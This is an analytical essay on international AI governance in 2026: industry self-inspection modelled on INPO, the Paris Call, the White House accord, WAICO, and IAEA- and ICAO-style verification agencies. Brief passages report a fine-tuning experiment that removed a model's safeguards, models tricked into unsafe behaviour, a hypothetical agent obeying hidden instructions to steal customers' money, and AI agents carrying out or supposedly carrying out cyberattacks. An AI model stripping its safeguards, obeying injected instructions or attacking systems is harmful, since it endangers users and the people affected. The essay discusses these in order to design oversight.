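The nuclear industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their INPO grades when it sets premiums. A plant can't go without insurance, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, requires operators to be able to pay for cleaning up after an accident.

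The NRC can also shut a plant down, and this power matters even when the NRC doesn't use it. INPO recognised the management problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania earlier than most and criticised them for years, but the company did little until the government ordered the plant closed. The NRC gave that order in March 1987, after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a damning assessment of its management, and the company's two most senior executives left within months.

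Plants did become more reliable. A typical American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and usually none by 2010. INPO was only partly responsible, because the NRC also tightened its rules and operators stood to make more money with fewer interruptions. The system also misses problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

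INPO keeps its reports from the public, which is a serious weakness by Buchanan and Keohane's standard. NRC staff can read the reports at the plants, which partly makes up for this. The public still has to trust the NRC to read them well, but it doesn't have to rely on the industry alone.

### Which conditions AI developers meet

| Condition | Nuclear operators | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
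| One company's failure hurts the others | Yes, through public opinion and by law | Partly |
| Little competition between members | Yes, mostly regional monopolies when INPO began | No |
| Agreement on good practice | Largely, after years of experience with similar reactors | Limited |
| Pressure among chief executives | Yes, with private grades | Possible, but there are no common grades |
| Insurance depends on membership | Yes | No |
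| A regulator that can stop operations | Yes | Not in the United States |

The biggest difference between utilities and AI developers is competition. A utility in Ohio couldn't take customers from one in Pennsylvania after a bad inspection, so it lost nothing by helping it. An AI developer can immediately sell to a rival's customers. An inspector from one developer might also learn how a rival trains its models, which is far more valuable than knowing how another company schedules its pump repairs.

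AI developers share some of the consequences of one another's accidents. The FTC investigation that became public in September covers several companies, not just OpenAI, whose agents had caused the most prominent incident. But no law makes Anthropic pay for OpenAI's accidents, and a developer may hope to look careful by comparison when a competitor has one.

Pressure among executives would be the easiest part to copy, since fewer than ten people lead the main American developers, but it would need grades that they all accept. The network of national institutes has had trouble agreeing on whether an agent passed a single test, so a fair grade for a whole company probably won't be possible soon.

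Governments could create the missing conditions by requiring frontier developers to carry insurance and giving a regulator the power to suspend a model. Insurers would then want to know which developers were careful, and might pay for an inspectorate themselves.

AI developers should keep inspection separate from any association that lobbies for them in Washington. The oil industry did not keep safety work separate in this way. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute for offshore drilling, modelled on the nuclear industry's INPO and independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby group. The lobby group instead set up a safety centre within its own organisation.

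### How states lend authority to ISO and ICANN

States can give a private body authority without taking it over. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental association in Geneva with one member per country. Some are government agencies, such as China's, and others are private, such as America's. A draft standard needs the support of two-thirds of the committee members who vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it.

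ISO can't make anyone follow its standards, but a 1995 World Trade Organization agreement requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A government that ignores an ISO standard may therefore have to defend itself in a trade dispute. The same could eventually apply to ISO's AI standards, including a 2023 standard on how organisations should manage the AI systems they develop or use.

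ISO has a better claim to legitimacy than a group of three companies, because each member country has a vote and governments chose to rely on its standards. In practice, companies that can afford it send many of the experts who draft those standards, so an equal vote doesn't give Kenya as much influence as Germany.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's system of addresses, including endings such as ".org". It first got its authority from the US government, which arranged for its creation in 1998 and supervised its central technical function under a contract until 2016. It now answers to a mixture of companies, technical experts, internet users and governments. Governments only advise, but when they agree on a piece of advice, the board needs a 60% majority to reject it.

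The operator of a domain ending such as ".org" usually needs a contract with ICANN, which gives ICANN a means of enforcement that the Frontier Model Forum lacks. ICANN is also subject to the law of California, where it is registered. In 2019, the non-profit that owned the ".org" registry agreed to sell it to an investment firm for more than $1.1 billion. California's attorney general, who supervises the state's charities, urged ICANN to reject the sale, and ICANN rejected it in April 2020.

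AI has no equivalent of the internet's address system, so a developer can release a model without a contract with anyone. States would have to make developers depend on an approved safety body, for example by buying only models it has tested. ICANN's history also suggests that a government can supervise a private body for its first years and then hand over control, although many other governments resented the American role during that time.

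### What governments and companies signed in Paris

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting, held partly by video, of governments, AI companies and researchers. It ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which governments and companies signed together.

The lists of signatories differ. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Canada's statement listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone appear only on the Dutch list, and the developer Sakana AI only on the Canadian one. The Call remained open to new signatories, which may explain the extra governments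 on the Dutch list but not Sakana AI's absence from it.

The US treasury secretary attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the United States didn't sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

The developers' firmest promise is to build ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. This goes further than most existing laws, which usually apply only once a model is on the market. Their promise on testing is much weaker. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer could turn away an evaluator and plausibly claim to have kept its word.

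Governments accepted tasks that only they can carry out. They promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised that the law must make clear who is responsible for large-scale harm. The signatories also agreed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". The word "recognized" could matter because it lets a government adopt a private body's standard, much as trade law lets governments adopt ISO standards.

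The Call assigns nobody to check any of this. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions, and that Japan's prime minister stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked enforcement power.

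### The White House accord and its auditors

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

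The US AI accord is one page long. It creates no legal requirement, penalty or supervising agency and names no auditors, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

These layers closely resemble the controls on a listed company's accounts. But auditors who depended on their clients for money missed or tolerated fraud at companies such as Enron. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board, supervised by the SEC, to inspect audit firms. The accord has neither safeguard, so an AI evaluator could help a developer improve its monitoring one month and assess that monitoring the next.

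Trump called the accord "morally binding", but only the companies made commitments in it. He didn't promise to inspect anything, publish the auditors' findings or stop buying from a company that broke its commitments.

### What a state's signature adds

A signature from a head of government mostly affects whether people believe the companies' promises. Audiences that trust that government are more likely to take the promises seriously, but a regulator in Beijing or Brasília may see Trump's name on the accord as a sign that it serves American industry.

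The signature can also be evidence that a law may follow. The accord includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company that expects the steps to become compulsory has some reason to start early. AI Central sees codification as the real benefit for the signatories, because they would have written the rules to match what they already do, while smaller developers would have to build audit teams and board committees from nothing. The objection about smaller developers' costs is fair, but it is less persuasive against a law that applies only to the most capable models.

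The companies' signatures may carry some legal force. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive customers, and it has charged companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary rules for transferring Europeans' personal data. A developer that publicly promised an independent audit and never arranged one might face a similar case. It would be much harder to prove that its controls were not "robust", since the accord doesn't define the word.

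In December, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies present. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes them as industry-backed guidelines that aren't meant to shape future regulation. The King can attract attention and powerful guests, but he can't order an audit or promise a law. Trump and the leaders in Paris could order audits and promise laws, or ask their legislatures to do so, but their signatures will matter more than his only if they use those powers.

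## What happens when several organisations claim the same role?

On 6 and 7 July 2026, the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Nine days later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which also aims to coordinate AI rules and help poorer countries use the technology. The OECD, the G20 and the network of national institutes work on parts of the same problem.

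The overlap has done little harm so far, partly because none of these organisations can make an AI developer do anything. It would matter much more if two of them set different safety standards for the same models, or if two inspectorates disagreed about whether a promise had been kept.

### What the WAICO agreement sets up

WAICO's Council will make decisions and its Secretariat will carry them out, according to an article-by-article explanation of the agreement by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. At least two-thirds of member states must attend a Council session for it to decide anything. They must first try to reach consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 signatories became members, a session would need 26 of them, and if exactly 26 attended and voted, 18 votes would be enough. China would have one vote and no veto.

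WAICO's members will pay annual contributions on a scale modelled on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which has ten contribution classes and a lower one for the least developed countries. WAICO may also earn money from its projects and accept gifts from companies, individuals and other governments. The Council must approve each gift, and no gift may distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore pay for a training centre if other members agreed.

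Safety is one of WAICO's four purposes, but most of its functions are about development, such as matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, training people, and encouraging open-source software. The function closest to safety work is aligning members' governance rules and technical standards. WAICO's functions don't include testing models, inspecting developers or collecting incident reports. Like the UN's scientific panel, WAICO has to stay out of military AI.

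The agreement also commits WAICO to promoting "convergence" with the UN's work on AI, but this gives the UN no control over WAICO's budget, staff or decisions. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might one day write binding rules, and that the UN's scientific panel would find them hard to ignore if it had to draft a legal instrument. This is speculative, since WAICO's stated function is to coordinate rules and the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy.

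### Progress since July

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). They were Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Another had signed by November.

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that the Russian government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China. Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification, so one more country may be enough.

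Such a low threshold lets WAICO start early, but perhaps with very few members. Magliveras warns that in an organisation of three states, two could hold a session and a single vote could carry a decision. A single vote would be enough only if the other state abstained, because a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. His broader point still holds, because China and one partner could adopt the financial rules and the first budget before most of the signatories had joined.

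### What supporters and critics expect

President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer to the call of the "Global South" (developing countries). UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing, called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres is now stepping down, and his successor may be less welcoming to WAICO.

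A commentary in the Chinese newspaper *Guangming Daily* describes WAICO as a response to fragmented governance and to too few developing countries taking part in it. A new organisation is an odd remedy for fragmentation, because it adds to the problem unless others close or follow its lead. The concern about participation is fair, since the network of national institutes, for instance, has one African member and none from Latin America.

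Supporters also expect practical benefits. China is offering 5,000 training places to developing countries, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Russian deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko said membership would help promote Russian technology in foreign markets, the news agency Interfax reported.

Critics of China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) disagree about what it is. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that China is building parallel institutions to make state control of information look normal. He says WAICO could help do this without replacing any existing forum, because its members could get used to Chinese approaches there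 and then promote them in more influential forums.

Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO looks more like an umbrella for projects that China already runs with individual countries than a place for writing norms. She expects Chinese standards to spread more through cheap models and infrastructure than through documents.

Her reading fits the list of functions better, though Caster's could still prove right once WAICO starts work. SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Its *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* leaves open whether WAICO members will have a real say or simply adopt China-led standards.

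Blablová also sees a possible benefit for safety. She cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. If WAICO's members demanded better testing before they adopted those models, Chinese developers would have a reason to listen. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies, so it could create a testing group without changing the agreement.

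### How the Global Partnership on AI joined the OECD

Overlapping organisations can sometimes merge. In 2018, Canada and France proposed an expert panel on AI like the one on climate change. The proposal became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which began work in June 2020 with 14 countries and the EU as members.

GPAI had no founding treaty or legal personality. The OECD provided its small secretariat. Research centres in Montreal and Paris supported its experts and relied heavily on Canadian and French public money. These experts could write a useful report on data or employment, but GPAI had no regular process for turning it into policy. The OECD had such a process through its committees, where governments negotiate. It also had its own network of AI experts and a set of AI principles that GPAI's members already accepted.

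GPAI and the OECD agreed in New Delhi in July 2024 to combine their work under GPAI's name. All OECD members joined, which raised the number of member countries from 28 to 44, not counting the EU. The six member countries outside the OECD are Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

The six take part in GPAI as equals, but they have no seat on the OECD Council, which controls the organisation that employs the staff. Governments as a whole also gained control relative to outside experts, who had seats on the old partnership's steering committee and now mostly advise.

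GPAI and the OECD merged fairly easily because they shared many members, a headquarters and a set of principles. WAICO and the OECD share very little of this. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia have joined GPAI and signed the WAICO agreement, so they could at least pass ideas between the two.

### The British plan for the G20 and the US-China dialogue

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, when Burnham hopes to win agreement on common AI principles that include independent verification. The G20 has no treaty or permanent staff, so the country holding the presidency sets the agenda and organises the talks for a year.

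In 2019, the G20 set a good precedent by endorsing AI principles taken from the OECD's, so China and Russia supported a text from an organisation to which neither belongs. But those principles were general, whereas independent verification would affect companies directly.

The United States might accept the phrase, since the accord that Trump signed with AI companies in September already includes outside auditors. But the companies choose those auditors, and other governments may want inspectors whom the companies can't choose. A G20 text that doesn't specify who verifies could satisfy everyone, but it would settle very little.

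After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the US government announced a regular bilateral dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November.

Talks between two states can be narrow and quick. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed, without having to ask anyone else, that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A direct channel for handling incidents could be just as useful if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other and officials had to find out quickly whether someone had ordered the attack. But a channel doesn't oblige either government to tell the truth, and it excludes other countries whose computers are at risk.

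### Who belongs to which forum

The table also includes the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention is legally binding on states that ratify it, and the EU, Britain and the United States have signed it, according to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*. The GPAI row gives the membership at the 2024 merger.

| Forum | US | China | UK | EU | India | Brazil | Kenya |
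|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Observer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WAICO | No | Ratified | No | No | No | Signed | Signed |
| GPAI at the OECD | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network of national institutes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| G20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| US-China dialogue | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
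| Council of Europe convention | Signed | No | Signed | Signed | No | No | No |

The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, meet in only three of these forums. In the General Assembly, other states can outvote them, but the resulting resolution doesn't bind their companies. In the G20, either can block a text. Their own dialogue could produce an important promise, such as to warn each other before a dangerous test, but no neutral party would check it.

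WAICO can decide how to share training places and which standards its members will use when they buy AI, but not what American developers must do before they release a model. GPAI can agree on definitions and advice for a wide range of democracies, though China has no part in drafting them. The network can agree on how to run a test, and each government decides what to do about a bad result.

The convention is the only finished text in the table that could legally bind its members on AI in general. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and members don't have to apply it to national security, so it would be a poor basis for rules on models that find security flaws or help to design weapons.

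Kenya is the only one of the seven that belongs to both WAICO and the network of institutes. If WAICO and the network recommended different tests for the same model, Kenyan officials would be the first to notice.

### Cihon, Maas and Kemp on centralisation

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, examines whether AI needs one central organisation. It draws on the history of trade, environmental and arms control bodies because almost none of today's AI bodies existed when it was written.

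There are two main arguments for centralising. A single organisation has more political weight than several small ones, and taking part in it costs less, since a poor country can't afford to send experts to a dozen meetings.

However, a central organisation may be slow to change when the technology does. If it starts to serve a state or industry it should supervise, no rival body can make up for that. It must also choose between strict rules and wide membership, because strict rules keep some states away.

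They thought two other considerations could favour either a central body or separate ones. One is forum shopping, in which a state takes an issue to whichever organisation is most likely to give it what it wants. The other is coordination, since separate bodies may contradict each other or learn to divide up the work. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation, but a badly designed one would be worse.

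### Forum shopping and duplicated work

Forum shopping has changed international rules before. In the 1980s, the United States and other rich countries were unhappy with the UN's intellectual property agency, where developing countries could block stronger patent rules, so they moved the issue to trade negotiations. The resulting 1994 treaty allowed trade penalties against countries that broke it.

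Both leading AI powers now choose their forums in a similar way. The United States voted against the members of the UN's panel but works in the network of institutes, where China is absent. China supports the UN's work and has also founded and hosts its own organisation, WAICO. Caster worries that China could use one to influence the other. If all 38 WAICO signatories voted together in the General Assembly, they would still need 27 more votes to reach the 65 required to block a budget.

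Smaller states can benefit from having a choice. A country that needs training for its officials can ask China, the UN and the OECD's members, and may get a better offer because they compete. It loses this advantage if accepting one offer cuts it off from the others, for example because its hospitals come to depend on one supplier's models.

The UN and WAICO both claim a role in AI capacity-building. At the Dialogue in Geneva, Guterres announced a global network for AI capacity-building and a global fund for AI, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). WAICO made capacity-building its first priority the same month. China had sponsored a 2024 UN resolution on the subject, with more than 140 co-sponsors, so governments had already agreed to do this work through the UN.

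Two training programmes can both be useful, because far more people need training than either can reach. But the duplication burdens officials, who have to apply to both, attend both sets of meetings and report to both. A ministry with five AI specialists might have one of them travelling most of the time. Cihon, Maas and Kemp's point about poor countries is therefore stronger than the general complaint that several bodies are doing the same thing.

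### Conflicting standards

WAICO hasn't written any standards yet, so none conflict with those of other organisations. But its agreement gives it the task of aligning standards, and the ITU, ISO, the network of institutes and the developers' planned authority are all working on related texts.

Suppose WAICO recommended a safety test made up of 500 harmful questions, and the network recommended testing whether an agent can resist hidden instructions. A Kenyan bank's new system might pass the first test and fail the second. The bank could truthfully say that the system met an international standard, and its customers wouldn't know that hidden instructions might make it send their money to a thief.

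Trade law could make overlapping claims harder to resolve, because it may be unclear which of two texts counts as the relevant international standard. A developer would then point to whichever text was easier to comply with.

Organisations that claim the same role can avoid conflict by borrowing each other's texts, as the G20 did when it drew on the OECD's AI principles. Detailed tests are harder to borrow than broad principles, because a government that helped to write a test has usually adjusted it to the models and languages it cares about.

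### Slow reform, capture and a single point of failure

A separate organisation isn't always faster to set up than a central one. WAICO was still not fully operational 16 months after China proposed it, about as long as the UN took to set up its scientific panel. There is better evidence that separate organisations are easier to reform. GPAI's members could change its structure four years after it began, partly because it was small and had no treaty to amend.

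The risk of capture depends on more than the voting rule. China has only one vote in WAICO, but it proposed the organisation, hosts it and was the first to ratify. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that China is also the depositary, the government that keeps the official record of who has joined. China may well provide much of the money and many of the experts, so a Council majority that disagreed with it might have trouble carrying out its decisions. Western states have a similar advantage at the OECD. As long as both organisations exist, a government that distrusts one can use the other.

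Fragmentation also provided some protection in 2026, because testing did not depend on a single body. The White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers, but American government testers could still examine them, and OpenAI later gave private evaluators access as well.

But several organisations can depend on the same few people and institutions. Bengio leads both of the main scientific assessments, and nearly everyone who tests American models needs consent from the same few companies and one government. Another organisation that also depended on them would produce more reports but would not remove the point of failure.

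### Which functions need a single body

Scientific assessment benefits from having more than one body, provided that they don't all use the same evidence, because readers can see from their disagreements which questions are open. Training can also have several providers, and the countries that receive it would gain more from a shared application form than from a merger of the providers.

Research on testing can also benefit from several organisations working separately. A Chinese institute with its own methods might find faults that all ten of the network's members had missed. But when a regulator has to decide whether a particular model passed, developers and customers need one agreed minimum test for each kind of risk. Several bodies can propose that test and several laboratories can run it, as long as one organisation keeps the official version and announces any changes.

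Incident reports can come in through many channels, public and private, but urgent warnings need a single contact point. If an agent is attacking hospitals in four countries, officials shouldn't have to work out whether to call WAICO, the UN or the network. The contact point needs to be staffed day and night and to pass the warning on to everyone, including governments that are not on good terms with each other.

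Duplication is most harmful when the role is checking compliance with a binding agreement. If two inspectorates had the same job, a state accused by one could ask the other for a second opinion, and its allies would have an excuse to accept whichever finding they preferred. Other organisations could still supply evidence or lend experts, but the parties to the agreement would have to say in advance whose finding counts.

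## Should a verification agency be inside the United Nations, linked to it or outside it?

If states ever agree on binding limits for frontier AI, they will need an agency to check compliance. The best arrangement is probably a separate treaty organisation that reports to the UN, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But the link to the UN would be less useful for AI than it is for nuclear material, because the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, can each veto action by the UN Security Council.

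### How the International Atomic Energy Agency is placed

The IAEA has its own founding treaty, its statute, which took effect in 1957. It is a related organisation of the UN, but the UN can't appoint its head, set its budget or close it.

Thirty-five member states sit on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The outgoing Board chooses 13 of them, mainly the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the whole membership elects the other 22. The Board decides most questions by simple majority, and no state has a veto. It also appoints the Director General, with the approval of the whole membership. Member states pay assessed contributions to a regular budget of more than €400 million a year.

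The IAEA reports to the General Assembly every year. Its Board must also report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the state has broken its commitments. The IAEA's own penalties are mild. It can stop technical assistance, ask for nuclear material back or suspend a state's membership rights. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member.

A state doesn't agree to inspections just by joining the IAEA. Most states accepted them under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which requires members without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The five states the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, admit inspectors only to facilities they choose to offer. An AI agency couldn't copy this exemption, because its most important inspections would be in those two countries.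 On this point the OPCW, which can inspect chemical plants in every member state, is a better model.

### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In May, it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion in 1990. IAEA inspectors then wiped surfaces at the site and analysed the dust. The results suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in several different years, so it probably had more plutonium than it had declared.

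American satellite pictures also showed two undeclared sites that looked like stores for nuclear waste. In February 1993, the Director General, Hans Blix, asked to inspect both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. The United States showed its pictures to the Board, which gave North Korea a month to comply. In March, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which required three months' notice.

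On 1 April, the Board voted 28 to 2 to find North Korea in breach and report it to the Security Council. China voted against, so the finding would have failed under a consensus rule.

The Council responded on 11 May with resolution 825, on which China abstained. The resolution called on North Korea to honour its safeguards agreement and reconsider its withdrawal, but imposed no sanctions. North Korea negotiated with the United States instead, and suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

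North Korea still didn't give inspectors full access. In March 1994, it stopped them from taking samples at its plutonium plant. The United States wanted a second resolution, but China would accept only a statement by the Council's president. In May, North Korea began to unload about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the ones they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. In early June, Blix reported that this evidence was lost.

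On 10 June, the Board suspended most of its technical assistance to North Korea, which left the IAEA three days later. The United States proposed sanctions, which China opposed. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and in October the United States and North Korea agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The Council asked the IAEA to monitor the freeze.

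The link to the Security Council turned a dispute with a technical agency into a question of international security. It gave the United States a lawful way to pursue sanctions and the IAEA political backing to monitor the freeze, which lasted until 2002. But it never got inspectors into the two waste sites. It is hard to say how much the threat of sanctions contributed to the agreement, because the United States was also considering an air strike.

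The UN Security Council can impose sanctions when no permanent member objects. In 2006, it imposed them on North Korea after its first nuclear test, and on Iran ten months after the IAEA's Board referred its case. But if an AI agency found a secret training run in the United States or China, the accused state could veto sanctions against itself. The UN Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions.

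### Checking the regulators, as in civil aviation

A verification agency could check national regulators and leave them to inspect the companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN specialised agency, works like this. Governments agreed to create it in 1944, and Finlay notes that it replaced a patchwork of national rules with a single framework. ICAO writes minimum safety standards and audits how well each state can enforce them, but it doesn't certify aircraft or fine airlines.

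The penalties come from other states. In May 2021, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided that Mexico's aviation authority no longer met ICAO's standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries that enforced agreed standards on their developers. Certified countries would refuse to import goods from uncertified countries if AI had been used anywhere in the supply chain, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. A country might have to apply both bans to be certified.

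This approach demands less from governments than foreign inspections do. Auditors could examine a regulator's procedures without access to a model's weights, and each importing country could act at its own border without the Security Council's approval.

National regulators are the weak point. The FAA let Boeing staff do much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX, and authorities elsewhere largely relied on the FAA's certificate. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator may be just as lenient towards a company that its government sees as a national champion. The United States also has no federal regulator that can stop a frontier model, so for now a verification agency would have little to certify there.

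Losing market access is also a stronger threat to small economies than to large ones. Mexico's airlines badly need American routes. A country that banned every product made with American AI would probably hurt itself more than it hurt the United States, unless many other countries joined the ban.

### Belfield's case for an atomic agency for AI

Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* for an agency that monitors companies and their data centres directly. His International AI Agency would set safety standards, check compliance and help more countries benefit from AI. He takes this dual mandate from the IAEA, which promotes nuclear energy and guards against its misuse.

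His argument depends on the size of frontier training runs. If computing use kept growing at its recent pace, the largest training run in 2030 would need about 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 did. The data centre would draw five gigawatts and hold tens of millions of chips. Regulators would have only five to ten companies to watch, and those companies would have trouble hiding such buildings. Auditors might not need to see the model. One proposed method is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run.

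Belfield would reinforce the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, the counterpart of the NPT. States without a certified system of regulation couldn't import the most advanced chips. He notes that ICAO has no comparable agreement behind it, which is one of the main differences between his plan and Trager's. Both plans, though, would make access to chips depend on certification.

He expects the agency to grow in stages. National institutes would test models, their network would develop shared methods, and AI summits would turn those methods into standards. Monitoring would begin with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and data centre inspections would come last. The IAEA also started small, with safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

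Critics have objected that states agreed about nuclear danger in 1957 but don't agree about AI. Belfield replied that tests of new models would supply evidence of the danger, and he was partly right. By 2026, tests and real incidents had persuaded many governments that AI agents could carry out dangerous cyberattacks. But such evidence doesn't always lead governments to share control of AI. The US government, for example, responded to powerful models partly by restricting foreigners' access to them.

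The second objection is that AI is software, which is much harder to track than uranium. Belfield answers that training requires huge, visible equipment even if the finished model is only a file. This answer works well for training but poorly for what happens afterwards. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. An inspector at a large data centre would not see this. Gomes still wants an international body comparable to the IAEA, but one that relies on safeguards built into chips.

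Belfield accepts that his plan would be much less attractive if developers found ways to train frontier models with less computing power or across many scattered sites.

Some critics also say that the IAEA failed. Belfield responds that most assessments consider it remarkably successful at agreeing on safeguards and detecting violations. North Korea is evidence for both views, because inspectors found problems with its declaration within months, but it eventually built nuclear weapons. An AI agency could probably detect violations well too, but it would need governments to stop them.

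A change in American policy has hurt the plan more than any of these objections. Belfield wanted to build the agency on national rules, including President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force.

### What each placement would allow

Suppose an agency suspects a company of starting a training run above an agreed limit without reporting it. The table compares three possible agencies. It assumes that the linked agency has a board modelled on the IAEA's and that the club has six member states, which decide by consensus.

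| | Organ of the UN General Assembly | Treaty agency linked to the UN | Club of six states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to enter the data centre | None without the state's consent | Yes, in states that accepted inspections | Yes, in the six if their agreement says so |
| Who can find a breach | The organ's experts | A majority of the Board | All six, including the accused |
| What can follow | A recommendation by the Assembly | Action by the Security Council, unless a permanent member vetoes it | Whatever penalties the six agreed in advance |

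### The case for a UN body

One argument for a UN body is that AI also poses risks to countries that don't build it. *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, says that most African and other developing countries use frontier models without producing any, but may suffer a disproportionate share of the fraud, cyberattacks and job losses. This seems plausible, although nobody has measured each country's share.

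The second premise is that people who bear a risk should have a say in how others control it. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) reports a Pakistani delegate's complaint at the UN's Global Dialogue in July that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Orembo adds that a model can pass every frontier test and still do harm where people use it, for instance in a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of loans. An agency run by rich countries might never test for such harm.

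Secretary-General António Guterres argued in November that only the UN can give everyone this voice, noting that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. But small states can have a voice in a separate organisation too. The IAEA had 178 members in 2024, by Belfield's count, and most of the seats on its Board are elected. Giving every state a voice is therefore a good reason to open an agency to all of them, but not to put it inside the UN.

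Legal immunity is a better reason to put the agency inside the UN. The United States joined the UN's immunities convention in 1970, so an agency inside the UN would already be covered there, while a separate one would have to ask the US government for the same protection. But the General Assembly can only make recommendations to states, so even with immunity, a body it created would need a treaty or each state's permission before its inspectors could enter a data centre.

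The Security Council can impose inspections, and it did so in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. It could do this only because Iraq had lost the war and had no veto. The Council's special commission found and destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons. But governments lent the commission most of its staff, and American intelligence used it to spy on Iraq, so being inside the UN did not by itself make the commission independent. In 1999, the Council replaced it with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees.

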